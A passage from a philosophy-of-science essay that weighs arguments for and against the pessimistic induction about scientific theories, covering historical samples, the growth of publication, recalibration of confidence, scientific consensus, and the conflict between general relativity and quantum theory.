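Mizrahi also did not limit his samples to successful theories, although the pessimist's argument is about those. The 2016 sample includes superstrings, which have yielded no successful predictions, and spinors, which are mathematical objects. Removing such entries could raise or lower the share that scientists have abandoned. Many of the other entries are not independent. At least six of the 32 accepted entries are about ions, including "ion", "ion pair" and "radical ion", and scientists would probably keep or abandon them together.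 The true margin of error is therefore wider than the table suggests.

Some of the classifications are questionable too. Mizrahi lists jumping genes as debated, although Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. He lists the multiverse as debated in this sample but as a current posit in another, which he drew from physics articles.

The most serious problem is using acceptance today as a measure of truth. The pessimist predicts that scientists will give up many theories they now accept, so their current acceptance does not count against the prediction. A physics dictionary from 1850 would have listed the ether as accepted. Mizrahi replies that anyone who says there is no caloric already claims to know something about unobservables. This is a good reply to someone who thinks such knowledge is impossible, but we can often learn that a theory is false without learning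 which theory is true.

Mizrahi also looked at how long ideas last. Chemists believed in phlogiston from about 1703 to 1780, but they have believed in oxygen and molecules for more than two centuries. He argues that we would find no such long-lived ideas if the history of science were a graveyard of theories. However, a pessimist who says that most theories fail can accept that a few last a long time. Long-lived ideas can also be abandoned, as the ether was, and Mizrahi himself notes that the ether in its broadest sense goes back to Aristotle.

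### Most scientific work is recent

Fahrbach (2011), in *How the growth of science ends theory change*, starts from the amount of work scientists have done. For about 300 years, the number of articles they publish each year has doubled every 15 to 20 years. With steady doubling, the share of all articles that appeared during the last *n* doublings is 1 − 1/2ⁿ. If the number doubles every 20 years, half of all articles are less than 20 years old and seven-eighths are less than 60. Fahrbach concludes, more cautiously, that at least 80% of all scientific work has taken place since 1950 and at least 95% since 1915.

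He supports these figures with counts of articles. Scientists published about 3 million articles between 1600 and 1915, and 60 to 80 million by 2010. The historian Derek de Solla Price, who first measured this growth, predicted in the 1960s that it would level off. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025) call that prediction incorrect in *The Scientization of Science*.

Scientists gave up every theory on Laudan's list more than a century before Fahrbach wrote, when they had done only about 5% of the scientific work completed by his time. He thinks we should look instead at how the most successful theories have fared over the last 50 to 80 years. His examples, all stable throughout that time, include evolution, the periodic table, the conservation of mass-energy, the claim that bacteria and viruses cause infectious diseases, and the claim that the brain is a network of neurons. He challenges antirealists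 to find even one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted during this period and later gave up.

Fahrbach admits that "most successful" is vague, and we risk calling a theory one of the best because it has survived. He has two answers. First, some theories are tested whenever anyone uses them. Every chemical reaction could in principle conflict with the periodic table, and chemists have carried out an enormous number of reactions. Second, he looks at the fields on Laudan's list, which nobody chose for their stability. When a theory on the list has an easily identified present successor, as phlogiston and caloric do, that successor has been stable for decades.

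The choice of examples limits what the argument can support. Fahrbach leaves fundamental physics off his list because he thinks it needs special treatment. Some of his other examples, such as past ice ages, are about things people could have seen. The argument is therefore stronger for germs and chemical elements than for curved spacetime.

It also supports only part of what a realist believes. Fahrbach divides the inference to truth into three steps:

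P(true | successful so far) = P(never refuted | successful so far) × P(empirically adequate | never refuted) × P(true | empirically adequate)

If each of the three steps has a probability of 0.95, the theory is about 86% likely to be true. The pessimistic induction is a reason to lower the first probability, and the stability of recent theories is a reason to keep it high. Stability cannot raise the last probability, which is the upper limit described earlier.

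Park reaches a similar conclusion by counting terms. Twentieth-century scientists introduced a huge number of terms, such as "neutron" and "DNA", and present theories imply that most of them refer to something real. He says that adding the failures of earlier centuries changes this proportion as little as a cup of salty water changes a lake. A pessimist might reply that twentieth-century science is current and so should not count as past. Park answers that the pessimist would need a reason to draw the line at 1900, and that any good reason would also be a reason not to project old failures onto recent theories.

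He suggests one such reason himself. Since about 1900 the sciences have been closely connected, so a new theory in one field has to fit well-tested theories in others. For example, a geologist's history of the Earth must now agree with the ages that physicists calculate from radioactive decay. This rules out some false theories before anyone accepts them. But it also makes modern theories more dependent on one another, so a mistake in a basic theory could spread to several fields.

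### Earlier scientists could have said the same

Wray (2018), in *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, says arguments like Fahrbach's tacitly appeal to epistemic privilege, the idea that we are better placed to find the truth than earlier scientists were. In a 2013 reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises, Wray imagines someone making Fahrbach's argument in 1950 or 1890. A scientist in 1890 could have said that most scientific work was recent and that the theories of the previous 60 years were holding up well, so the older failures did not matter. Wray thinks we know this argument would have misled people, and we have no better reason to trust it now.

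The mathematics of growth supports Wray. If the yearly number of articles always doubles every 20 years, then at any date seven-eighths of all scientific work so far is less than 60 years old. That was as true in 1890 as it is today, so the percentage cannot make our position special.

However, the 1890 argument would have led people to trust not only the ether but also evolution and the periodic table, which are both on Fahrbach's list. Fahrbach can also point to the total amount of work, which has grown more than twentyfold since 1915. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that Wray treats science as equally far from the truth in every period. If present theories are closer to the truth than past ones, scientists are less likely to overturn them.

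Whether twenty times as many articles means much more testing is another question. Fahrbach tries to show that old rates of change no longer apply. Physicists changed their theory of light at least four times before 1915, while scientists in all fields published about 3 million articles. That is more than one change per million articles. He says that scientists now publish over 6 million articles a year, so at the old rate we should expect a revolution every two months. (His own totals imply between 2 and 4 million a year, but even two revolutions a year would be absurd.)

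One explanation is that theories have become more stable. Another is that an article now contributes less to testing a basic theory than it used to. Florian Müller argues for such diminishing returns because establishing basic results usually takes much less time than making progress in an advanced science. Both explanations fit the numbers, so we can't judge from the number of articles alone how severely scientists have tested a theory.

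Recent theories have also had little time to fail. Suppose that every theory eventually falls, and that half of the theories scientists accept at any time fall within the next 100 years. If the number of new theories doubles every 20 years, the share of all theories ever proposed that are still accepted is

100 / (100 + 20) ≈ 83%

This is slightly more than the share of accepted entries in Mizrahi's 2016 sample, which was 80%. If the number of theories grows as fast as the number of articles, we would therefore find roughly his result even if every theory were eventually going to be rejected.

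Medical researchers have a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They record how long each of these patients has survived so far and use that to estimate the death rate, rather than counting them as cured. Ruhmkorff suggests treating theories the same way, and asking historians which theories scientists accepted, when they accepted them and when they gave them up.

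If someone had named ten leading theories in 1950 and all ten had survived to 2010, that would be evidence of stability. If half of all theories fell within 100 years, the chance of all ten surviving would be 1 in 64, assuming that theories fail independently. But if half fell within 500 years, the chance would be about 44%, so their survival would not show that the theories will last forever. Fahrbach's list is weaker evidence because he drew it up after the theories had survived.

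Gerald Doppelt argues that current theories differ from past ones in the quality of their evidence. In a passage that Park quotes, Doppelt says our best theories have a degree of confirmation "impossible for their predecessors", because earlier scientists knew of fewer kinds of phenomena. On this view, only truth can explain the success of the best current theories, while the lesser success of older theories does not need that explanation.

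The pessimist can answer that earlier theories also met higher standards than the ones before them, and were rejected anyway. Doppelt replies that standards change more slowly than theories do, so today's are unlikely to rise much soon. Even if so, better evidence can overturn a theory while standards stay the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports Alai's objection that Doppelt cannot explain the novel predictions of past theories without admitting that those theories were partly true. The prediction of a bright spot from Fresnel's theory of light, for example, was a striking success by any standard. A realist who says this success needs no explanation weakens the case for trusting today's theories because of their own striking successes.

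### Failures that rule out suspects

Ruhmkorff has a different statistical objection, which would apply even if the sample were fair. Suppose the detective Hercule Poirot finds that the first five suspects in a murder have good alibis. Because he knows that somebody did it, he concludes that the remaining suspects are more likely to be guilty, not that the sixth is probably innocent too. Theories about the same subject are like suspects, because at most one of several conflicting theories can be true. If there are only a few plausible ones, rejecting some should make us more confident in those that remain.

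The true theory may not be among the candidates, though. Ruhmkorff compares this to an urn that contained 100 balls, one red and 99 white. The red ball is the true theory and the white balls are false ones. There is a 10% chance that the red ball has fallen out. We draw the balls one at a time, and so far all of them have been white.

| White balls drawn | Probability that the red ball has leaked out | Probability that the next ball is red |
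|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 90 | 53% | 4.7% |
| 99 | 92% | 8.3% |

The probabilities in both columns rise. Each failure makes the next theory more likely to be true, as Ruhmkorff says, but also makes it more likely that the true theory was never in the urn. After 99 failures, the last theory is nine times as likely to be true as the first one was, but it is still probably false. If the initial chance of a leak had been only 1 in 1,000, the last ball would be about 91% likely to be red. How pessimistic we should be after many failures therefore depends on how likely we initially thought it was that scientists' candidates included the true theory.

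Science also differs from the urn because scientists do not begin with a full list of theories. When somebody thinks of a new and better theory, an optimist may conclude that one fewer alternative remains to be found, while a pessimist may conclude that scientists are bad at thinking of alternatives. Ruhmkorff argues that Bayes's theorem requires neither conclusion, since nobody had assigned the new theory a prior probability. The pessimist therefore needs separate evidence that plausible unconceived theories exist.

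This objection works best within a single subject. Rejecting caloric removes a rival to the modern theory of heat but does little to narrow down the possible theories of heredity. If scientists in many different fields kept accepting false theories, that would still be some reason to doubt their methods, however many theories had been ruled out in each field.

### One field at a time

Ruhmkorff also thinks that a pessimistic argument about all of science undermines itself. It uses induction, a scientific method, to conclude that most results of scientific methods are false. A pessimist who studies only one field can avoid this problem by relying on methods that are not in doubt there.

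Ruhmkorff's example is medicine. In 2005 John Ioannidis examined 45 studies that had each reported an effective treatment and received more than 1,000 citations. Later and more powerful studies contradicted 7 of them, found an effect less than half as large in another 7, and supported 20. No one had seriously tested the remaining 11. So of the 34 retested results, 14, or 41%, did not hold up, though with so few studies the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 58%. For example, a 1993 study appeared to show that vitamin E protects against heart disease, but a more powerful study in 2000 found no effect.

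Ioannidis's sample comes much closer to a fair test than any list of discarded theories. Published results are easy to count, and citations are a rough measure of how widely people accepted them. All the studies appeared between 1990 and 2003, and researchers used similar methods throughout. Ioannidis also identified likely causes of error, which help us tell which current results to doubt. Five of the six studies that had not assigned patients to treatments at random failed to hold up, and the studies that later research contradicted were usually smaller than those it confirmed.

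The results were early claims about whether a treatment works, which is mostly a question about observable effects. So they do not cast doubt on the theory that germs cause disease, which has far more evidence behind it. Fahrbach therefore accepts this kind of pessimism about clinical studies but says that a single study is not one of our most successful theories. Ruhmkorff adds that collecting such results for every field could not justify pessimism about science in general, because pessimists would have to trust the research that established the failure rates.

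Fields differ a great deal in how stable their claims about unobservables have been. Chemists have kept the periodic table since the nineteenth century, while physicists have changed their minds about the nature of light several times. A pessimist therefore has a better case about fundamental physics than about chemistry, and a single rate for all of science would hide the difference. But the more narrowly we define a field, the fewer past theories it contains. If we judged general relativity by the record of theories of gravity since Newton, for example, we would have only one very successful predecessor to count, Newton's own.

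## Whether past error should lower trust in present evidence

Even if we had a complete and fair record of every theory scientists have discarded, someone who believes quantum theory because of atomic spectra could question whether that record is relevant to her belief. The experiments that ended the phlogiston theory were about burning, and they do not weaken the evidence from spectra.

Roush argues in *Optimism about the Pessimistic Induction* that the record can count against quantum theory only through what it shows about the people who believe it. The pessimist must then claim that earlier scientists were unreliable, because they often believed false theories on what seemed to be good evidence; that we are like them in the relevant way, and so are unreliable too; and that people who learn they are unreliable should lower their confidence. Roush accepts the claim about confidence but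 thinks the pessimist has not shown that we are like our predecessors.

Philosophers outside this debate usually call second-order evidence "higher-order evidence". In one of their standard examples, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot works out that she has enough fuel and then learns that a lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning. She has learned nothing about the fuel, but most people think she should now be less sure of her answer.

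Expecting to be wrong about something is not enough to lower trust in present evidence. Roush considers an author who believes every sentence in her book but admits in the preface that it probably contains mistakes. If she is 95% confident of each sentence, and the sentences are independent, she should be only about 5% confident that any 59 of them are all true. So she can be almost certain that she has made a mistake somewhere and still be 95% confident of each sentence. In the same way, a realist can accept Tolstoy's prediction that some theories will fall and still be confident of each one.

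### Matching confidence to reliability

The pessimist therefore has to show that scientists' beliefs are true less often than their confidence suggests. Under Roush's rule for such cases, someone who believes a claim to degree x should change her confidence to y if she learns that the claims she believes to that degree are true with probability y. For example, if she is 95% confident and learns that such judgements are right 60% of the time, she should become 60% confident.

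The rule can also raise confidence. Roush imagines someone who hears a forecast of a 30% chance of rain and becomes 30% confident that it will rain. If it has rained on 60% of such days in the past, this person should raise that confidence to 60%.

The axioms of probability do not require a person to match her confidence to her reliability. They connect her beliefs about rain with one another, but not with her beliefs about how good she is at predicting rain. Roush defends the rule by pointing to its benefits. For example, jurors tend to believe witnesses in proportion to the witnesses' confidence, so a witness who is 95% sure but right only 60% of the time will mislead them.

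The rule also limits how far a record of error should lower our confidence. If 20% of judgements like ours are wrong, we should be 80% confident in ours, which is different from treating all theories as equally plausible. Roush uses this point against creationists who argue that schools should teach rival views because science is fallible.

But it matters which past judgements we count. Suppose the witness who was right 60% of the time saw half her cases by daylight and half at night, and was right in 90% of the daylight cases and 30% of the night ones. If she saw today's suspect by daylight, her confidence should be 90%, not 60%. Realists similarly think that present science deserves more confidence than the overall record of science suggests.

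### Whether we are like our predecessors

Roush's main reason for thinking we differ from earlier scientists is that we use different methods. We can judge a method without counting how often it has led to the truth, just as an engineer can judge a machine by its mechanism. One method is more reliable than another if it catches every error the other catches and some that the other misses.

A man who has jumped from a 60-storey building passes the fortieth floor and expects to stay unharmed because he has been unharmed on every floor so far. He would not make that mistake if he also used what he knew about falling bodies. Scientists have added many checks against such mistakes over time, including control groups, randomised experiments and better statistics, and computers let them examine far more data.

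A pessimist can object that earlier scientists also had newer methods than their predecessors and were still wrong. Roush replies that the induction did not apply to them either, and that the pessimist has to show that our new methods leave us just as unreliable. This reply seems inadequate. Imagine a gambler who has lost money with ten betting systems and is trying a new one tonight. We would expect him to lose again unless we knew something about how the new system works. So Roush's argument depends on her examples of how particular methods catch errors, not on the mere fact that methods have changed.

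Kyle Stanford's version of the induction is harder to answer in this way because it concerns scientists' ability to think of alternative theories, which better instruments or statistics may not improve. Today's theorists have the same kind of minds as Darwin, and Stanford sees no reason to think they overlook fewer possibilities.

Roush answers that since the early twentieth century scientists have had ways to rule out large classes of theories without thinking of each one. In a randomised trial, for example, researchers decide by coin toss which patients receive a drug, so other causes of recovery, including ones nobody has thought of, will probably be spread evenly between the two groups. But a successful trial shows only that the drug works, and many unconceived theories might explain how.

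Physicists can sometimes test a whole class of theories about unobservables at once. In 1964 John Bell proved that a class of theories about hidden properties of particles, in which no influence travels faster than light, must disagree with quantum mechanics about certain measurements. Experiments later agreed with quantum mechanics, which counted against every theory in that class, including those nobody had written down. The experiments did not show which of the remaining theories is true. New methods can therefore reduce the problem Stanford describes, but how much varies from one theory to another.

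Roush also thinks we have to look at particular cases. She accepts that the pessimist's argument might apply to a replacement theory if scientists had used no new methods since the theory it replaced. She thinks special relativity escapes the argument because earlier physicists had mostly assumed that the speed of light is different for observers in relative motion, whereas Michelson and Morley tested this with an experiment. But she thinks we do not yet have much right to be confident in our most general theories.

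We do not have to settle who has the burden of proof. In a later paper, Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, extended the rule to people who are unsure how reliable they are. Suppose that theories like ours are true 95% of the time if our methods have improved enough, but only 20% of the time if we are no better than our predecessors. Someone who thinks it 10% likely that we are no better can average the two figures:

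0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875

If she thinks it 50% likely that we are like earlier scientists, her confidence should be about 58%. So a pessimist can lower our confidence without proving the resemblance, but the effect is small if the resemblance is unlikely.

### Do failures show incompetence?

Lipton (2000), in *Tracking Track Records*, questions whether past failures show that even past scientists were bad at their work. He calls an induction strong if its premises would have been false had its conclusion been false. The pessimistic induction seems to fail this test, because the past theories would still have been false if the present ones were true.

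As Lipton recognises, this objection would also rule out distrusting a habitual liar, since his earlier lies would still have been lies even if what he says today were true. We distrust him because his lies show that he is dishonest, and a dishonest person will probably lie again. The pessimist likewise has to infer from past false theories that scientists are incompetent, and from their incompetence that present theories are false too. Lipton objects that competent scientists also produce many false theories, because they make progress by proposing theories and rejecting the ones that fail.

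A run of failures is evidence of incompetence to the extent that it is more likely with incompetent scientists than with competent ones. Suppose three theories in a field have failed in a row. If the chance of this was 60% with competent scientists and 95% with incompetent ones, the failures multiply the odds of incompetence by only about 1.6. If ten had failed, and the chances were 5% and 80%, the failures would multiply the odds by 16. Lipton thinks the central question is whether scientists who were going to reach the truth would have reached it already, and he doubts that they would have.

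### Does any fact license the induction?

Shech (2018) raises a more basic objection in *Historical Inductions Meet the Material Theory*. According to Norton's material theory of induction, an inductive argument is good because of facts about its subject, not because of its form. If a few samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element have the same physical properties. We can't make the same inference about wax, because different kinds of wax have different melting points. Shech argues that scientific theories, like waxes, vary too much for us to infer from the failure of past theories that present ones are false.

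A seminar handout by Brett Park (2021) sets out the facts that Shech considers and rejects. Scientists might all use the same method, but "the scientific method" names many very different procedures. Scientists might share the same traits, but they vary too much. Successful theories might all succeed for some reason other than truth, but realists deny this, and the pessimist could establish it only by another disputed induction.

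Shech also denies that the limits of human minds could support Stanford's argument. Scientists may have limited imaginations, but it does not follow that another theory fits the evidence. If the pessimist assumes that one always does, the argument no longer depends on history. Park finds this the weakest part of the paper, because he doesn't see why a claim about what is possible could not justify an induction. His objection seems fair, since if serious alternatives usually exist and people usually overlook them, we would have a reason to expect the same today. The pessimist still has to show that both are true of the theory in question.

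Like Ruhmkorff, Shech allows that pessimistic inductions can work in a single field such as medicine, where many studies share flaws, such as small samples, that can justify the induction.

Optimists about science as a whole, like pessimists, must justify generalising from some theories to others. In *Inductive Skepticism in Scientific Antirealism*, Norton doubts that Mizrahi was entitled to generalise from his random sample to all theories. If theories have too little in common for past failures to be evidence about present theories, then past successes are not evidence about them either.

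### Whether present evidence should outweigh the record

Norton thinks the most serious fault of the pessimistic induction is that it asks us to distrust our best theories without looking at the evidence for them, an objection he credits to Psillos. For example, we believe that the universe began in a hot, dense state because galaxies are moving apart and faint radiation reaches us from every direction. Norton finds it absurd to tell an astronomer to doubt that the Earth goes round the Sun because Ptolemy thought otherwise. He accepts that past mistakes are a reason for caution in assessing the evidence, but he thinks the evidence should come first.

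A pessimist will answer, as Wray answered Fahrbach, that earlier scientists could have said the same. They also judged their evidence to be strong, so the record partly shows how often evidence of that kind misleads people. In *Extensional Scientific Realism vs. Intensional Scientific Realism*, Seungbae Park discusses a related claim by the philosopher Fitzpatrick, that realists can escape the induction by relying only on the particular evidence for each theory. Park replies that if this works at all, it is because such realists implicitly rely on something that all believable theories have in common. He has a point, because anyone who trusts a theory for its strong evidence assumes that evidence of that strength usually leads to the truth, and the record bears on that assumption.

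*Understanding scientific progress* treats the historical record as higher-order evidence. It doubts that the record undermines all current theories, but argues that a run of failures in one field can undermine a new theory there. Its example is heredity. Darwin, Galton and Weismann had each proposed a theory that biologists later rejected. Between 1902 and 1904, Walter Sutton and Theodor Boveri used good evidence from grasshoppers and sea urchins to argue that chromosomes carry hereditary information, which biologists still believe. Even so, the paper argues, the three earlier failures meant that nobody in 1905 could know that the chromosome theory was true.

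Suppose we begin with no idea how often theories of heredity are true when they have the kind of evidence that Darwin, Galton and Weismann had. If we treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after their three theories failed, the next such theory has a 20% probability of being true. If the chromosome theory had no better evidence than those three, the pessimist would be right to give it a probability of only 20%, however convincing the evidence seemed.

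But suppose that Sutton and Boveri also had results unlike anything their predecessors had, and that these results were 20 times as probable if the chromosome theory was true as if it was false. The results would raise the theory's probability from 20% to 83%. Without the three failures we would have started at 50%, and the same results would have taken us to 95%, so the record matters, but much less than the new evidence.

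This calculation counts only the evidence that goes beyond what earlier theories had. Norton is therefore right to object to a pessimist who stops at 20% without asking whether the present evidence is better. But he cannot give all the present evidence full weight, because some of it is the kind that has misled people before. Realists need to show how much better the evidence for a theory is than the evidence for its failed predecessors. That is easier for the Earth's motion round the Sun, which astronomers can now confirm in many independent ways, than for a recent theory that only a few experiments have tested.

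When we have hardly any evidence about a particular case, we can reasonably rely mostly on the track record. *Some problems with particularism* describes a similar argument about conspiracy theories. Most have been false, so we can judge a new one very probably false before examining the evidence for it. There is little reason to think that new ones are true more often than old ones. Even so, a confession or authentic documents could change our minds about a particular theory.

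### Does the pessimistic induction undermine itself?

Norton agrees with Ruhmkorff that the pessimistic induction defeats itself. He adds that if we cannot trust induction in our best sciences, where people do it most carefully, we have even less reason to trust a loose induction from the history of science.

This is a good objection to anyone who distrusts all induction, but Stanford doubts only reasoning by elimination. Historians do not need to settle any question about the nature of heredity to learn from Darwin's letters and books that he had not thought of Galton's idea. A pessimist can consistently trust ordinary historical evidence and distrust some theories about unobservables, though she has to explain where she draws the line.

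Lipton similarly complains that the pessimist practices "judo epistemology", which tries to use the strength of science against it. Suppose an experiment refutes an old theory and supports its replacement. According to the pessimist, the result supports the new theory directly but also counts against it by adding another failed theory to the record.

That is odd but not contradictory. A student who corrects a mistake in her arithmetic has good reason to prefer the new answer. But she has also learned that she makes mistakes in problems like this one, so she should check the new answer carefully. And, as we saw, a pessimist can sometimes count failures without trusting the latest theory, as with the four conflicting theories of heredity, at least three of which must be false.

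Vecsey concludes that the pessimistic induction is internally unstable, and that realists therefore need not answer it. But a realist who accepts present science, and agrees that it implies many successful past theories are false, has a problem even if no pessimist raises it.

Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions, Unconceived Alternatives, and Unconceived Objections*, applies Stanford's argument to philosophy. Philosophers have often failed to think of serious objections to their own views. If Stanford's reasoning is sound, antirealism probably faces serious objections that nobody has thought of, so we should not believe it. But the same is true of realism, which is also a philosophical view. If Mizrahi's argument works, it gives us a reason to suspend judgement about both.

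### Scientific consensus as favourable evidence

Second-order evidence can also raise confidence. If the pilot learned that her oxygen supply was normal and that three other pilots had independently reached the same answer about the fuel, she could be more confident in it. Vickers argues in *Identifying Future-Proof Science* (2022) that agreement among scientists can likewise raise confidence in a theory.

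As Alai explains, Vickers wants to identify "future-proof" claims, which scientists will never reject, apart from minor adjustments. He thinks nobody can do this by examining the first-order evidence, because there is too much of it and judging it requires expertise in too many subjects. He proposes a simpler test, on which a claim is future-proof if the scientists competent to judge it form a large and diverse community and at least 95% of them regard it as an established fact. Claims that fail the test may still be true.

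Vickers's main evidence is historical. He says scientists have never rejected a claim that met these conditions. He finds that when they gave up a widely held belief, at least about 6% of the specialists had still been debating it. He also lists 30 claims or bodies of knowledge that met the conditions long ago and have survived. He thinks agreement among nearly all scientists is a good sign because they gain a lot by finding mistakes in accepted ideas, so they are very hard to convince.

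The historical evidence is weaker than it sounds. Even if the 30 claims were a random sample, a failure rate of nearly 10% would leave about a 5% chance that none had failed. Nobody polled physicists about the ether in 1880, so it is hard to know whether 94% or 96% believed in it. Historians who know that a theory fell may also look harder for people who doubted it. And because the test requires a large and diverse community, most claims that pass it are probably recent and have had little time to fail.

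The test can be hard to apply today as well. Alai mentions the claim that human activity is causing global warming. Very few scientists reject it, but whether those who do make up more than 5% depends on whom we count as competent. In other cases the answer is clear. Alai cites the philosopher Alberto Cordero's observation that physicists agree on certain basic claims of quantum mechanics, although they disagree about how to interpret the theory.

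Alai's main worry is that scientists could reach a consensus for reasons unrelated to truth, such as a wish to conform. He therefore tries to show that good evidence can explain the consensus. In the nineteenth century, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's theory to predict the position of an unknown planet, Neptune, to within one degree. One degree on either side of the right position covers 2 of the 360 degrees in a circle, so Alai puts the probability of such a success by luck at 1 in 180. He concludes that the claims Adams and Le Verrier needed from Newton's theory had only a 1 in 180 chance of being false, and says that this reasoning does not require a prior.

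Howson's objection applies here, because 1 in 180 is only a false-positive rate. If the claims had started with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the successful prediction would have raised it to only about 15%. Alai replies that scientists do not choose theories at random and have reliable ways of finding true ones. That may be correct, but it amounts to giving their theories a reasonable prior and assumes the reliability that the pessimist doubts.

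Alai accepts a weaker version of Vickers's conclusion, that if 95% of specialists regard something as a fact, it is probably at least partly true. "All swans are white" is false, because some Australian swans are black, but it implies the true claim that all European swans are white. A scientific claim could be partly true in the same way, and we might not know which part will last. Vickers thinks that a claim only half-way to the truth would probably never reach 95% agreement. Alai is less sure, because there has been very wide agreement in the past on claims that were far from completely true.

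How much a consensus should affect someone depends on what she already knows. A person who cannot assess the evidence for the chromosome theory can reasonably rely on the thousands of biologists who can. A specialist has already examined much of the same evidence, so she would count it twice if she treated their agreement as entirely new support. She still learns from it that others have looked for mistakes in her reasoning and found none. But if they all learned the same arguments from the same textbooks, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

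Lasting agreement also does not establish that a claim about unobservables is true. Scientists might believe an empirically adequate theory forever, and its claims about electrons would then be future-proof but could still be false.

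## Whether theories that contradict each other can be close to the truth

Physicists rely on both general relativity and quantum theory, and both predict extremely well. But the two theories contradict each other if we take both to be strictly true. A realist who thinks we should believe our best theories therefore has to say what to believe when two of them conflict.

### Where the two theories conflict

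In general relativity, matter curves spacetime, and the curvature depends on where the matter is. In quantum theory, a particle can be in a superposition of positions, a state that combines several positions without singling one out. Monton, in *Prolegomena to Any Future Physics-Based Metaphysics*, points out that general relativity has no superpositions of spacetimes. It therefore does not specify how a particle in a superposition of two places curves the spacetime around it.

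Monton also describes a conflict about clocks. General relativity implies that a clock at the bottom of a building runs slower than one at the top, and precise experiments have confirmed effects of this kind. Ordinary quantum theory assumes a fixed, flat spacetime, in which both clocks would run at the same rate. This conflict seems less serious, because physicists can also apply quantum theory to particles in a fixed curved spacetime, where the lower clock does run slower. So the experiments are evidence against the assumption of flat spacetime more than against quantum theory itself.

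An incomplete theory does not have to contradict anything. The Standard Model of particle physics covers the known particles and every known force except gravity. A theory that leaves something out can still be right about what it covers.

A theory can also conflict with data. Special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, leaves out gravity's effect on time and so implies that the two clocks in the building keep the same time. The clocks keep different times, so special relativity is strictly false, whatever other theories imply. Putnam argued in 1967 that special relativity showed future events to be as real as present ones, which settled an old question about time. Monton objects that a false theory cannot settle this, at least without a further argument that its successors will also imply it.

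Finally, physicists can agree on a theory's equations and disagree about what the equations mean. The measurement problem is that the basic equation of quantum theory implies that a device measuring a particle in a superposition will itself enter a superposition of readings, but we only see one reading. Hugh Everett proposed that every reading occurs, each in its own branch of the world. David Bohm proposed that particles always have definite positions and that a wave guides them. Collapse theories change the equation so that superpositions of large objects quickly end.

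Profumo (2026), in *Cosmology as Representation*, says that approaches to quantum mechanics such as Everett's, Bohm's and collapse theories describe very different worlds but make the same observable predictions. That is roughly right for Everett and Bohm, but collapse theories predict small deviations that experiments could detect. Where the predictions are the same, no measurement can favour one approach over another. One response is to believe only what does not depend on which approach is chosen. Ladyman and Lorenzetti, in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*, describe a proposal of this kind by Fraser and Vickers, who argue that their realism about quantum mechanics is compatible with all the main realist interpretations.

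### What a contradiction does to the probabilities

The probabilities of two contradictory theories cannot add up to more than 1, so the theories cannot both be more than 50% likely to be true. Someone who is 90% confident that quantum theory is strictly true can be at most 10% confident that general relativity is. The successes of quantum electrodynamics, however precise, cannot change this. (Boge's upper limit on the prior, in fields with several conflicting classes of theory, rests on the same fact.)

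The limit alone does not make either theory improbable, because one of them could still be true. Monton draws the stronger conclusion that both are almost certainly false, because the evidence for each theory is also evidence against the other.

Suppose, for example, that we initially give general relativity and quantum theory a probability of 45% each and leave 10% for other theories, including any that nobody has thought of. Suppose also that if either theory is true, its own evidence is certain but the other's evidence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring, and that if neither is true, all the evidence together has a 1 in 10 chance. Once we have both kinds of evidence, each theory is about 4% likely to be true, and there is a 92% chance that neither is.

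This result depends on the 1 in 10 figure, which is a likelihood on the catchall and therefore hard to justify. If it were 1 in 1,000, the evidence would leave all three probabilities unchanged. However, the argument does not depend entirely on such figures. Physicists also doubt that general relativity is strictly true because it cannot describe the gravity of matter in a superposition, and there is strong evidence that matter can be in one.

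Monton stresses that this is not an argument for antirealism. A realist can hold that science aims at true theories and still doubt that it has found them. The argument would no longer apply if physicists had a single consistent theory that fitted all the evidence. String theory and loop quantum gravity are attempts at such a theory, but no experiment has confirmed either.

Physicists may find out sooner whether gravity follows quantum rules. Two groups proposed an experiment in 2017 in which researchers would put each of two tiny masses into a superposition of two positions and let them affect each other only through gravity. They would then check whether the masses had become entangled, which means that neither has a complete quantum state of its own. Many physicists would take entanglement as proof that gravity is not classical. In 2025, however, Joseph Aziz and Richard Howl argued that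 classical gravity could also entangle the masses, though the effect would depend differently on the set-up. If they are right, the experimenters would also have to measure how strong the entanglement is to rule out classical gravity. Even a clear result would not show which theory of quantum gravity is correct.

### Approximately true in which respects?

Realists usually claim only that our best theories are approximately true, and contradictory theories can both be approximately true. If one person says a door is 200 cm high and another says 201 cm, they contradict each other, but both may be close to the true height. The 50% limit then no longer applies, so a realist can be 95% confident that general relativity is approximately true and equally confident that quantum theory is.

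Monton replies that we must ask in what respects a theory is approximately true, and to what degree. General relativity and astronomers' observations together imply that the universe began a finite time ago. But if we trace its history backwards, matter gets denser and hotter until it reaches energies at which nobody knows the physics. Paul Steinhardt and Neil Turok have proposed a model in which the universe contracts, bounces and expands again, perhaps without a beginning. If they are right, general relativity is still approximately true about how matter curves spacetime, but wrong about whether the universe had a beginning.

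The faint radiation and receding galaxies that Norton cites are good evidence that the universe was once hot and dense, but much weaker evidence that nothing came before, since the bouncing model also includes a hot, dense stage. So a realist who says that general relativity is approximately true still has to say which of its consequences to believe.

The philosopher Ned Hall, whom Monton quotes, is confident that a methane molecule is tetrahedral but has no confidence that current physics is close to the truth about what matter fundamentally is. That combination seems sensible. Monton agrees that it would be an interesting puzzle to explain how we could know the first without knowing the second, and he had not seen anyone solve it.

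### Theories with built-in limits

Some philosophers of physics think that effective theories can solve this puzzle. An effective theory is one whose own mathematics indicates the range of distances or energies within which it can be trusted. Rivat (2020), in *Effective Theories and Infinite Idealizations*, gives a simple example based on Newton's law of gravity. For a body at distance r from a mass m, the law gives an acceleration of Gm/r², where G is a constant. To turn it into an effective theory, we add every correction of a certain form:

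acceleration = (Gm/r²) × [1 + a₁(r₀/r) + a₂(r₀/r)² + a₃(r₀/r)³ + ...]

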